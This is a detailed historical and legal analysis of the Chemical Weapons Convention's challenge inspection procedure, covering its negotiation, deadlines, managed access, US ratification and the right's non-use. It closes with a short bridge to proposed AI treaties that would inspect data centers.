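The chairman's paper of October 1991 was four pages long, according to the UN's catalogue. The treaty that 130 states signed in Paris in January 1993 had 25 paragraphs on consultation and challenge inspection in Article IX and another 61 on the inspection procedure in its Verification Annex. It kept much of the method in the American paper of July 1991 but gave the inspected state less control.

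### The drafts of 1992

In January 1992 the Conference on Disarmament appointed Ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany chairman of its chemical weapons committee. According to the Conference's report for that year, he at first ran the talks on challenge inspection himself and left most of the other disputes to colleagues.

On 19 March Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a complete draft treaty. By then the rolling text had grown to at least 220 pages. McCormack explains in *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that Australia did not want to replace that text. The Australian draft kept all the language that delegations had agreed on and offered a compromise on every point still in dispute, to show that the delegations could finish within the year.

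Twenty-three members of the Conference publicly praised the draft, and von Wagner drew heavily on it. McCormack, whose stated aim was to describe Australia's contribution, thinks the talks would not have ended in 1992 without the draft. That is hard to test, because the Conference had already set itself the deadline and von Wagner had his own text on challenge inspection, dated a week before Evans spoke. Co-sponsoring the American paper of July 1991 had probably also helped Australia judge what Washington would accept.

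On 4 June twelve delegations, including China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan, submitted a joint paper on Article IX. Five days later the committee assigned the article to Michael Weston of Britain, with Ahmad Kamal of Pakistan and Gérard Errera of France as "main advocates". The three men probably represented the main camps. Pakistan had signed the joint paper, France had tried to make the American paper stricter, and Britain had devised much of managed access.

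Von Wagner presented a full draft treaty on 22 June, with his own solutions where delegations still disagreed. Fourteen delegations proposed joint amendments in July. He revised the text in August, and the Conference adopted it on 3 September.

### Who gave way

Four days after his June draft, von Wagner issued the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which records the delegations' differing positions without naming them. Some would have given an inspected state only a few hours to prepare before admitting inspectors, while others would have accepted 72 hours or wanted 144. One suggestion was six months, long enough to dismantle a factory. Von Wagner's draft allowed up to 48 hours in what he considered the normal case, and up to 120 if the state had secrets to protect that were unrelated to chemical weapons.

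Positions on access ranged from allowing nearly unrestricted entry to sometimes allowing only a flight over the site. The draft required access on the ground, under managed access rules. Some delegations also wanted quotas on the inspections that a state could request or receive, but the quotas had too little support.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an American government commentary, reports that the United States wanted inspections to go ahead automatically, while certain developing countries feared abuse and wanted the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of elected member states, to decide whether each one should take place. The American position had changed since 1984, when the US draft required a five-member panel to approve every request. Under the compromise, inspections go ahead unless the council stops them.

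The United States gave up two of the seven days of delay in its July 1991 paper and, more importantly, the inspected state's power to keep part of the requested site outside the final boundary. Governments that had wanted stricter inspections accepted a delay of several days and negotiated access to buildings. The developing countries did not get the approval vote they had wanted, but a state could refuse to admit the accuser's observer, and an accuser that abused the procedure might have to pay for the inspection.

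Von Wagner presented all this as one package with the rest of the treaty. The negotiating body worked by consensus, and a government that reopened a clause it disliked risked losing something it had won elsewhere.

### The request and the vote

Suppose a government suspects a foreign paint factory of secretly making nerve agent. It can first ask the OPCW's Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, whether an inspection team is available, without naming the country. If no team is free, it can wait and keep its suspicion to itself.

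The requesting country sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must identify the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the proposed observer. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. Under the American commentary's interpretation of this phrase, the requesting government can leave out sensitive intelligence, which addresses the old worry about exposing intelligence sources.

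The requesting government can withhold the exact location for longer. It only has to supply it in time for the Director-General to pass it to the inspected state, which must happen at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival.

Meanwhile the Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. That takes 31 of the council's 41 votes. Von Wagner's June draft gave the council 40 seats, so 30 votes would have been enough.

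Masahiko Asada (2006), in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls this a "red light" formula because the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. If 30 members vote to stop it and the others cannot get instructions from their capitals within 12 hours, the inspection goes ahead even though no member has voted for it.

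Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the vote. If both have seats on the council, 39 members can vote, but blocking the inspection still requires three quarters of "all its members", which on a plain reading remains 31 votes. Nine members can therefore prevent the council from blocking it by abstaining. The Western group has ten seats, so if the United States requested an inspection of a council member from another region, the other nine Western members could ensure on their own that the inspection was not blocked.

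A state would therefore need supporters in almost every region to avoid an inspection. Under the American draft of 1984, three of the panel's five members might have been able to block a request. Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

Another advantage of a seat on the council is that members learn of a request as soon as it arrives, which may be days before the inspected state gets formal notice. An agreement within its regional group gives the United States a permanent seat, so it would know early that inspectors were coming, though not necessarily where they were going.

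### The timetable for an undeclared site

Part X of the Verification Annex sets the deadlines, and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces them with the rest of the procedure. The table applies them to the paint factory, an undeclared site, and assumes that the inspectors land at 8 a.m. on a Monday. It shows the slowest schedule the rules allow if the accuser gives the shortest notice.

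| Hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | In the example | What happens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before | Sunday, 8 p.m. | The inspected state learns the location |
| 0 | Monday, 8 a.m. | The inspectors arrive at the point of entry |
| 12 | Monday, 8 p.m. | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
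| 36 | Tuesday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start their own monitoring |
| 108 | Friday, 8 p.m. | The inspectors get inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The next Tuesday, 8 a.m. | The inspection ends, after up to 84 hours |

The state therefore has 12 plus 108 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. The whole process can take 204 hours, or eight and a half days.

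The 12 hours' notice is a minimum, and the accusing state can give more. The 84 hours do not include briefings, and the inspected state can agree to extend them.

Von Wagner's normal case of 48 hours is an expectation, not a deadline. A state that accepts the requested perimeter must bring the inspectors to it within 36 hours of their arrival, which is 48 hours after the shortest notice. But Part X sets only the general limit of 108 hours for letting them into an undeclared site. Even a state that accepts the perimeter could use all of that time, although it must provide access as soon as possible.

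Most declared sites have a faster timetable. The state must bring inspectors to the site within 24 hours of their arrival and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours. Inspectors must therefore be let in within 27 hours of arrival, or 39 hours after the shortest notice. At a declared laboratory for developing chemical weapons, the state has 12 hours at the perimeter to negotiate access, so the limit is 36 hours after arrival. Some declared plants get the slow timetable because Part X treats plants that make only unlisted chemicals as undeclared.

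According to the American commentary, negotiators did not want a challenge inspection to give a declared plant more warning than a routine one. The result is still a little odd, because inspectors get in fastest at places they can visit anyway and wait longest at undeclared sites.

### Drawing the perimeter

The requesting state draws the requested perimeter on a diagram, with coordinates to the nearest second if possible (a second of latitude is about 30 metres). The line must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. According to the American commentary, without this rule the requesting state could draw the perimeter along a building's outer walls and then demand to go inside, because the inspected state must always give access within the perimeter.

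If the inspected state does not accept the requested perimeter, it can propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the entire requested perimeter, so the state cannot leave out the suspicious building. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the alternative becomes the final perimeter. The inspectors must still get inside the requested perimeter by the 108-hour deadline.

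A state may want a larger perimeter to keep the inspectors further away while they wait. If the paint factory stood in a large industrial estate, the government could propose a perimeter two kilometres out, and the inspectors would spend up to three days watching from there.

The treaty discourages this by saying that the requested and alternative perimeters should, as a rule, be closely related. The state should try to meet at least two of three tests: the alternative perimeter does not enclose a much larger area, it runs a short and uniform distance from the requested one, and inspectors can see part of the requested perimeter from it.

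But the rule uses "should" throughout. According to the American commentary, the inspected state can ultimately put the line wherever it likes, as long as the line encloses the requested site. The United States wanted this freedom partly for constitutional reasons. It could, for example, run the line across public land so that inspectors would not have to stand on private property without the owner's consent.

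### Watching the exits and sampling the air

Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the inspected state must start recording all vehicles that leave the requested perimeter. It can keep a log, take photographs or film the gates, or it can let some of the inspectors do this.

With the shortest notice, nobody has to record the traffic for the first 24 hours, and the inspectors might not see it for 48. Asada calls monitoring by the inspected state "utterly meaningless" if that state is hiding a violation. This is perhaps too harsh for a private factory whose government does not know what it makes. But a government that owns the nerve agent can hardly be trusted to record its own lorries removing it.

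Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can watch the exits, photograph the traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but the host can limit what they see inside. People on foot and private passenger cars are exempt from inspection, so a worker could drive home with a flask of nerve agent in the boot, but the factory could not move a reactor or a few hundred shells this way. With both the Fourth Amendment and military secrets in mind, American negotiators also insisted on the phrase "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles", to make clear that inspectors had no right to check every vehicle.

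The inspectors can also start testing for chemicals in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside of the perimeter, using monitoring instruments and taking wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. They do not need the host's permission, and they can continue until the inspection ends. Asada considers this testing particularly useful because it is hard to make chemical weapons without releasing telltale substances.

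Inside the perimeter, by contrast, the inspectors must negotiate every sample, so they have a stronger right to test a ditch outside the fence than a reactor within it. The distance from the plant to the fence therefore matters. A sample taken 20 metres downwind of the paint factory may contain traces of nerve agent or its ingredients, while one taken two kilometres away may contain none, or traces from another plant.

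### Negotiated access inside the site

The treaty's central bargain is that a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection but can negotiate what the inspectors see. Article IX obliges every member to permit such an inspection unless the council has stopped it. The American commentary contrasts this with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which allowed a state to refuse one.

Inside the site, the inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take measures to protect national security and take account of its constitution. It may not use either reason to conceal a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and go further only as necessary.

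Part X lists methods the inspected state can use, most of which Britain had tried in its practice inspections. Staff can remove papers, log off computers and cover equipment. They can offer random selective access to buildings or rooms. In exceptional cases they can admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

The state can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. This largely answers the Pentagon's worry that air samples could reveal how a stealth aircraft is made. But the treaty bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, including new ones not on its lists, and a state that had invented such a chemical could use the same limit to keep inspectors from finding it.

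A state that keeps inspectors away from something must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the place or object has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At the Nevada hangar, American officials could shroud the secret aircraft, open the storerooms and let the inspectors test the floor for nerve agent.

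It is less clear how far a state can restrict access to a building. Under von Wagner's explanatory note, full access is the starting point, and a host must admit at least one inspector, however sensitive the place. The American commentary concludes that a state can deny access to buildings altogether. It notes that the list of protective methods is open-ended, the treaty does not define a sensitive installation, and a state does not have to explain why it needs protection.

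The wording of the treaty supports the American reading somewhat better. Admitting a single inspector is only one example on the list, and nothing in Part X makes it the minimum. But von Wagner's view fits the purpose of the treaty, because a building that inspectors may not enter is an obvious place for a cheat to hide weapons.

On either reading, the treaty requires the state to make an effort but not to succeed. This protects an honest government that cannot prove its innocence without revealing an important secret. A guilty government can claim to be in the same position, and the inspectors may be unable to tell the difference.

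### Constitutions and private owners

The reference to constitutions gave the United States the legal exception it had sought, so the country would not break the treaty if a judge refused a warrant to search a private factory.

Asada points out that this departs from the ordinary rule of international law that a state cannot use its constitution as an excuse for not carrying out a treaty. He accepts that the clause solves a real dilemma, since other countries also protect their citizens from unreasonable searches. But he thinks it weakens inspections, and considers it an open question whether the ban on using the clause to hide violations would work.

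National laws can leave gaps even without a constitutional dispute. According to Asada, Japan's law implementing the treaty fines private owners who turn inspectors away, but the government does not obtain a warrant and force entry. An owner with something serious to hide might therefore choose to pay the fine and keep inspectors out.

### The observer and the report

The requesting state may send an observer with the team, but only if the inspected state agrees. Some delegations had wanted the requesting state to have a right to send an observer, while others considered an observer an infringement of their sovereignty. Von Wagner argued that insisting on an observer could look like distrust of the OPCW's own inspectors, but that an observer accepted by both sides could build confidence.

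The inspected state is expected, as a rule, to accept an observer from the state that requested the inspection, and the final report records any refusal. The observer can come to the perimeter, advise the inspectors and stay in contact with his or her embassy. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings, but the host decides how far into the site the observer may go. The Americans could therefore admit inspectors to the Nevada hangar while keeping a Russian observer at the perimeter.

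The inspectors send a preliminary report to the Director-General within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters, and the inspected state gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end. The state can ask the OPCW's staff to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the staff decide whether to remove it.

The inspectors' report must cover how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job. This partly fills a gap in the July 1991 paper, which apparently gave nobody the power to rule that a host's alternative evidence was inadequate. Inspectors still cannot force entry, but they can tell every member that the host refused access and that they could not settle the suspicion as a result.

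The treaty leaves the response to an inspection report to politics. Some developing countries wanted an international body to decide whether a state had broken the treaty, while the United States wanted each government to judge for itself. Under the compromise, the Executive Council reviews the report and addresses any concerns, but according to the American commentary, it cannot rule that a violation has occurred. Von Wagner defended this as a way to avoid a formal decision that people could misuse as a public verdict.

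The council can still ask a state to correct the problem. If the state does not, the conference of all members can suspend its rights under the treaty. In grave and urgent cases, the council must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

### The treaty and the two American proposals

The treaty is stricter on waiting time and access than the July 1991 paper, and it covers much the same range of sites. It is more lenient on refusal in one way, because the council can vote to stop a request.

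| | American draft, 1984 | American paper, July 1991 | Treaty, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Government sites under the strict procedure; private sites under one that allowed refusal | Any site, government or private | Any site, government or private |
| Notice | 48 hours | Up to seven days before access | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive; access within 108 hours of arrival |
| Refusal | None at government sites, once a panel had approved the request | No refusal of the inspection, but the host could close any area | No refusal, but 31 of the council's 41 members can stop a request |
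| Access | Unimpeded | The host had the final say on boundary and access, and owed other evidence where it denied access | Negotiated within the requested perimeter; the host must make every reasonable effort to show compliance otherwise |

Compared with the 1984 draft, the treaty covers more places and makes inspection requests much harder to block, but it allows a longer wait before inspection and less access. Someone concerned mainly about hidden private factories could reasonably prefer the treaty, although the 1984 terms were plainly stricter for military bases.

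The right to request an inspection of "any site" extends to a member's military bases abroad, but a country that has not joined the treaty does not have to let inspectors onto its territory. A member with a base in such a country must take all necessary measures to get them in, but if it fails, it only has to show that it tried. Asada accepts this as unavoidable, but it means a cheating member could keep weapons at a base in a friendly non-member state.

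Where both countries are members, inspectors have a right to enter, even if the two are enemies. Asada gives the example of the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Cuba could request an inspection there, and the United States would have to accept it. Cuba, as the host country, would have to help the inspectors.

### Whether five days matter

Asada is not sure that five days is too long to leave a suspected violator alone with the evidence. He quotes an arms control expert who argued that a chemical weapons plant is very difficult to clean, and that modern equipment could find traces of an agent in the vessels where it was made even after extensive scrubbing. Other experts agreed.

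The five-day delay is also less useful to a cheating government than it sounds, because inspectors can be at the perimeter after two days. The 1984 draft would have let them into a government site after 48 hours' notice. Under the treaty, if the accuser gives the shortest notice allowed, inspectors must be watching the exits within the same 48 hours. A government therefore has about as much time to remove shells or equipment by lorry under the treaty as it would have had under the draft. The other three days help only with what it can do inside the perimeter, such as cleaning a plant.

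Traces are most useful when inspectors are examining a factory. If the government behind the paint factory scrubs its reactors, the inspectors may still find nerve agent in a seal or a drain. If it removes a reactor on the first day, it has to explain the gap in the pipework. Traces are less useful for detecting sealed shells, which may leave no residue on a storeroom floor and which soldiers can remove long before the inspectors arrive.

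Finding a chemical does not always show whether a site has violated the treaty. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, would be suspicious in a drain at a missile depot but would prove little at an ink factory.

Asada is mainly concerned with whether inspectors can reach the vessels at all. Traces that last for months are no help if the host has closed the room that contains them, or if inspectors may enter only a fifth of the building and choose a part that does not contain the traces. In either case, an inspection after two days would miss the same evidence as one after five. Samples from outside the perimeter may partly make up for the lack of access if the perimeter is close enough.

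The answer also depends on how small a violation the inspectors need to find. Asada reports that the negotiators are said to have considered about one tonne militarily significant. The treaty lets a member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes such as research. A plant that makes nerve agent by the tonne is hard to clean in five days, but a laboratory that makes a few kilograms, which could be enough for a terrorist attack, has much less equipment to scrub or throw away.

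## American ratification and the unused inspection right, 1993–2026

President Bush signed the treaty a week before he left office, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate did not approve it until April 1997, five days before it took effect. By then, American opponents had attacked the inspections as both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for American companies.

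### The case against the treaty

The conservative Heritage Foundation made both charges in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* (1994). It quoted a 1991 report by Pentagon contractors, who thought detecting most kinds of cheating would be "highly unlikely if not impossible". In one of their scenarios, a country builds a secret plant to make the nerve agent tabun, stores the agent in bulk, then destroys the plant and decontaminates the site. Inspectors who arrived afterwards would find little there, whether they came in two days or seven.

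The foundation also complained that inspectors would visit American plants that nobody suspected of wrongdoing, perhaps including farm businesses that used certain fertilizers or pesticides. It said inspectors would have "unimpeded access", but it also described how a host could cover equipment and limit which of them entered an area. It expected the OPCW to cost at least $500 million a year. The budget averaged about $65 million in the first years, according to *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (Levy 1999).

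Both charges could be true, since inspections could burden honest companies and still fail to catch a dishonest government. But the charges call for opposite remedies, because any rule that keeps inspectors out of an American laboratory also keeps them out of an Iranian one.

The Heritage Foundation wanted to replace equal treatment with a new treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and a few other countries could keep chemical weapons, and the Foundation said the United States would be exempt from intrusive inspections. This would have solved the reciprocity problem for Washington, but other countries seem unlikely to have agreed. Developing countries had already objected when the United States wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile for a few years.

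Supporters mostly compared the treaty with having no treaty. Three former defence secretaries, whose statement appears in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), pointed out that the United States had already decided under Reagan to get rid of most of its chemical weapons. They argued that it therefore made sense to require other countries to do the same, and that the inspections would help Washington monitor them. This is a good reply to the charge of weakness, because the tabun plant would be no easier to find without a treaty.

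Smithson reports that the chemical industry repeatedly called the convention's reporting and inspection burdens "reasonable and acceptable" and lobbied for ratification.

The treaty nearly became an issue in the 1996 presidential election. In September the Senate's foreign relations committee recommended approval in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996), subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations. The Republican candidate, Bob Dole, then warned senators about "illusory" arms deals, and the White House withdrew the treaty from consideration. Dole decided to support it shortly before the Senate voted in April 1997.

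### The Senate's conditions

In early 1997 the White House and Senate leaders spent about 60 hours negotiating conditions for approving the treaty. They agreed on 28, and on 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. The conditions bound the president in dealings with the Senate but did not change the treaty.

Condition 28 dealt with the Fourth Amendment. If the owner of a site did not consent to a challenge inspection, the government would have to get a criminal search warrant from a judge. An administrative warrant, which requires less evidence, would be enough for a routine inspection of a declared plant.

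Condition 18 banned sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. The ban seems to have been a late addition, since the summary of 23 agreed conditions that Senator Joseph Biden circulated on 15 April does not include it.

Another condition set strict standards for sharing American intelligence with the OPCW. Neither Biden's summary nor the certifications that Clinton sent to Congress after the vote mention a presidential power to refuse an inspection. Congress put that power in the law implementing the treaty.

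### The law of October 1998

Congress took another year and a half to pass this law. The US Congress' *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1998* (1998) combined one version with sanctions on companies that helped Iran build missiles. The final version was part of a large spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998.

A single sentence in Title 22 of the U.S. Code allows the president to deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The threat does not have to be serious or even likely. The provision covers both routine and challenge inspections, and it does not require the president to offer any other evidence of compliance.

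Levy concludes that the American law "directly contradicts" the treaty, which gives members no right to refuse inspections. Asada, however, argues that the treaty obliges the United States to let inspectors in but does not govern what laws it may pass, so the country would break the treaty only if a president refused an inspection under that law.

The president's power to refuse an inspection went further than even the American proposal of July 1991, which did not let a host turn inspectors away altogether. Managed access already protected secrets such as the aircraft in the Nevada hangar, so the power to refuse would matter mainly if a president wanted to keep inspectors away from a site entirely.

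Some officials in the Clinton administration called the provision standard wording or said that no president would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a Republican, replied that in that case it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". He had a point, because a power that the United States never meant to use gave it little protection while giving other governments a model for their own laws.

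The rules on warrants are easier to reconcile with the treaty, which lets a state take account of its constitution. The government must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. They must also give the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting state provided.

Probable cause is a stricter standard than the treaty's, which requires the accusing state to have only a concern about compliance. A judge might therefore refuse a warrant for a request that was valid under the treaty, and the United States would then have to negotiate whatever access it could.

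Stockton had suggested in 1992 that an administrative warrant might be enough for an undeclared site. If that was right, Congress required more evidence than the Constitution did. The treaty allows for constitutional obligations but does not mention stricter rules added by a legislature, so the United States might have trouble relying on that allowance if a judge refused a criminal warrant but would have granted an administrative one.

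The U.S. Code also requires that the notice to the site's owner include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the requesting state has supplied. An owner who was secretly making nerve agent would therefore learn at least part of what the requesting state knew.

The warrant rules protect only private owners, so the president's power to refuse inspections matters most at army bases and intelligence stations, the sites that had worried the Pentagon in 1991.

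The law repeats the Senate's ban on sending samples abroad for analysis. Inspectors can still enter a site, but the ban can stop them from proving what they found. The treaty lets them send samples to accredited laboratories, which can identify chemicals that portable equipment misses. Biden said the ban "opens a huge loophole" for countries that might violate the treaty.

Officials suggested that the Pentagon could donate a mobile laboratory to the OPCW. Smithson doubted that this would work, because the OPCW's members would have to approve the laboratory as inspection equipment and many had already voted for less capable instruments. Other governments would also have reason to distrust an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would distrust a suspected violator's analysis of its own sample.

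A third exemption affected only routine inspections. American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments that plants should declare mixtures containing more than 30 per cent of certain listed chemicals. Congress set the threshold at 80 per cent, which meant fewer declared plants and fewer inspections. Smithson found no sign that the chemical industry had asked for any of the three exemptions.

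### The United States as a host

OPCW inspectors began visiting American military sites in mid-1997. Smithson's detailed account of these visits relies partly on anonymous interviews. On one early inspection, the team brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved equipment. On another occasion, the escorts rejected equipment because the tape sealing it had a different name from the one on the official list.

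Other disputes had more effect on verification. The treaty lets inspectors tag chemical munitions so they can track them until destruction and choose some to sample. American officials wanted only two tags in each storage building and eventually accepted three. They kept to that limit even when a building held munitions with two different agents, though Smithson thought such a building needed at least six.

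They also refused to let inspectors weigh the large steel containers that held chemical agent in bulk, citing safety, although industry often weighs containers of the same type. In private, officials admitted that some containers had never been completely full and that some of the agent had evaporated, so weighing them would have shown that the American declaration was inaccurate. They were protecting themselves from embarrassment, since the containers held no military secret.

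The inspectors graded their hosts' cooperation as excellent, very good or good, and the United States consistently received the lowest grade. One person familiar with the visits said American officials treated every inspection "like it was a challenge inspection". Disputes became less frequent over time, and the Americans later lent the inspectors some equipment.

Russia and South Korea, which also had chemical weapons to destroy, repeated the American reasons for limiting tags and samples almost word for word. India objected to weighing equipment. It had a seat on the Executive Council and had seen the American inspection agreement, although Smithson allows that it may have learned of the American practice in some other way. Two countries told the head of the OPCW, José Bustani, that they would copy the American ban on sending samples abroad.

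The American example made it easier for these governments to resist, because Washington could hardly object to arguments it had used itself. They might have resisted anyway. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that let hosts photocopy inspectors' notebooks, and they did not need an American example to think of it.

The United States was also years late in declaring its chemical industry, which put it in violation of the treaty. Until it did, inspectors could not routinely visit its commercial plants. Levy reports that European governments protested because their countries had received almost 60 per cent of industry inspections in 1998. She blames the delay on the bureaucracy in Washington rather than the companies.

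### Blinded instruments

The OPCW's main portable instrument for identifying chemicals is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. It separates the chemicals in a sample and breaks each one into electrically charged fragments. Software then compares the pattern of fragment masses with a library of known chemicals.

The OPCW protects commercial and military secrets with "blinding" software, which hides part of a sample's test results. Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the highest, the instrument shows only whether the sample contains any chemical on the treaty's most restricted list, without identifying it.

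This protection prevents the chemist from seeing whether a pattern matches the library exactly or only in part, or whether the machine is working properly, so a false alarm is hard to recognise. The team also cannot easily change the level later, so it may need a second machine for a more detailed analysis.

Inspectors would have to send a sample to an outside laboratory to identify a poison that is not on the treaty's lists, and American law bars them from using one abroad. If a secret American programme made a new nerve agent, the two restrictions together would make it very hard for foreign experts to identify it from a sample.

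Inspectors cannot make up for this by testing everything. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse no more than about seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. Experts at Tucker's 2002 workshop suggested that inspectors should instead offer to do all their analysis in front of the host. The host would then know what the inspectors had seen, but the inspectors would still leave with that information.

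### The record since 1997

Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, writes in the volume that includes Asada's chapter that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. The treaty's first review conference noted in its 2003 final document that there had been none. Asada found that this was still true in 2005.

The evidence for later years is less direct. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as "uncharted territory". In July 2025 the OPCW's director-general was still reporting to the Executive Council on the staff's readiness to carry out a challenge inspection (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). There is no public sign of a request up to late 2026. A secret one is unlikely, because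 every request goes to all 41 members of the council, and the experts at Tucker's workshop expected news of any request to leak.

Members have suspected one another of violations. At the 2003 conference the United States said it believed that Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical weapon, and also named Sudan. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay. In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, called challenge inspections a "flexible and indispensable tool", but the United States did not request one in Iran.

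### Why nobody has asked

One explanation for the unused inspection right is fear of retaliation. When the United States accused Iran of breaking the treaty in 2003, Iran made the same accusation in return and cited the American law among its complaints. If the United States had requested an inspection, Iran could have requested one at an American base. The president would then have had to admit the inspectors or break the treaty by using the power to refuse them.

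This explains American caution better than it explains other countries' caution. Britain argued around 2000 that members should use challenge inspections fairly often, and its trials had prepared it to receive them even at nuclear weapons sites. It therefore had less to fear from a request in return, but it did not request an inspection either.

Governments also want to protect their sources, which makes requesting an inspection harder but not impossible. They can leave secret intelligence out of the formal request, but the inspectors need to know which building to search and what to look for. A government can tell them privately, but must then trust them with the information. Press reports and other public material can help, and might sometimes be enough.

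Fear of an inconclusive result probably matters more, because it affects every government. Asada argues that the public might take a failure to find evidence as proof of innocence. The United States would then find it harder to justify sanctions or other measures of its own, so it might prefer to leave a country under suspicion.

The experts at Tucker's workshop thought that a guilty state would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that held chemical shells, because obstruction would look bad, but less so than being caught with the shells. They advised governments to say from the start that an inspection might clarify a concern without finding conclusive evidence of a violation. That is sensible advice, but a government that follows it has to accept the political damage of making an accusation for a result that may settle nothing.

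Short of requesting an inspection, a member can ask another for an explanation, which that state must give within ten days, or ask the Executive Council to obtain one. Mathews reports that several members have settled their concerns this way. Consultations suit missing declarations and honest mistakes, but a state that is hiding weapons can respond as required and use the time to move them.

In Syria the OPCW has relied on fact-finding missions and visits arranged with the government. In 2025 the two sides postponed a visit to a military base because the area was unsafe, and the team went in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The base held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In May, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors, with help from the Syrian authorities, had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs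 and rockets.

These visits found weapons, so inspectors can examine an undeclared site without a challenge inspection. But the visits took place after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, when the new authorities wanted the inspectors to come. Syria had been a member since 2013, and any other member could have requested a challenge inspection while Assad was in power. That right apparently did not deter his government from keeping undeclared weapons.

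Even governments at war with each other have turned to other methods. Russia regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, and Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, reports that Moscow expected a visit from OPCW experts in 2027.

The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more dramatic the first request becomes. The workshop's participants thought one or two requests a year would be healthy, but worried that a trivial one could do as much harm as none. Many developing countries did not want challenge inspections to become normal. India said that entering someone else's house should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity", and China regarded a challenge inspection as a last resort.

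Lack of money has become a further obstacle to challenge inspections. The OPCW had no separate budget for them in 2002, so holding one would have meant fewer routine visits. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid what it owed. The shortfall could discourage a request now, but it cannot explain why none was made in the previous 29 years.

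### How much the retreat of 1991 contributed

The American retreat probably made an inconclusive result more likely, because it helped give hosts more time and more control over access. Tucker reports that the Pentagon considers the 108-hour limit on access an absolute right, although others dispute this. At practice inspections on American bases, the hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible, and a government that expects such a reception has less reason to request an inspection.

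Stricter terms would still have left a ban on chemical weapons hard to verify. Asada illustrates the difficulty with the experience of UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far greater powers than the OPCW. Whatever their rights of access, inspectors would also have needed good information about where to look.

The 1984 terms would have increased the fear of retaliation. An American request to inspect a site in Iran could have led to foreign inspectors having unimpeded access to an American base within two days. The United States might have been even more reluctant to request the first inspection. It might also never have joined the treaty, which would have failed in the Senate if eight of its supporters had voted no. Many senators already wanted more protection than managed access provided.

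The retreat and the later caution both seem to have come from the wish to keep foreign inspectors away from American secrets. That wish led to the July 1991 paper and later to the president's power to refuse an inspection. It does not explain why the other members also left the right unused, since any of them could have requested an inspection of a country other than the United States.

The decision not to adopt a milder "ad hoc" inspection may have mattered as much. Britain proposed it in 1989 as an inspection that a state could request at any site without accusing anyone of a violation. Asada reports that developing countries rejected it because it was too much like a challenge inspection and would have brought more inspectors to their factories. South Africa suggested something similar in 2000. By then the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted a comparable procedure for nuclear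 sites, but the chemical treaty still has no procedure between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection.

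## Why the United States and China would face the same problem over AI

No state is known to have used its right to a challenge inspection, but researchers have copied the idea into several recent proposals for AI treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven would send inspectors to data centers, and six include challenge inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for a "pause button" that would stop very large training runs.

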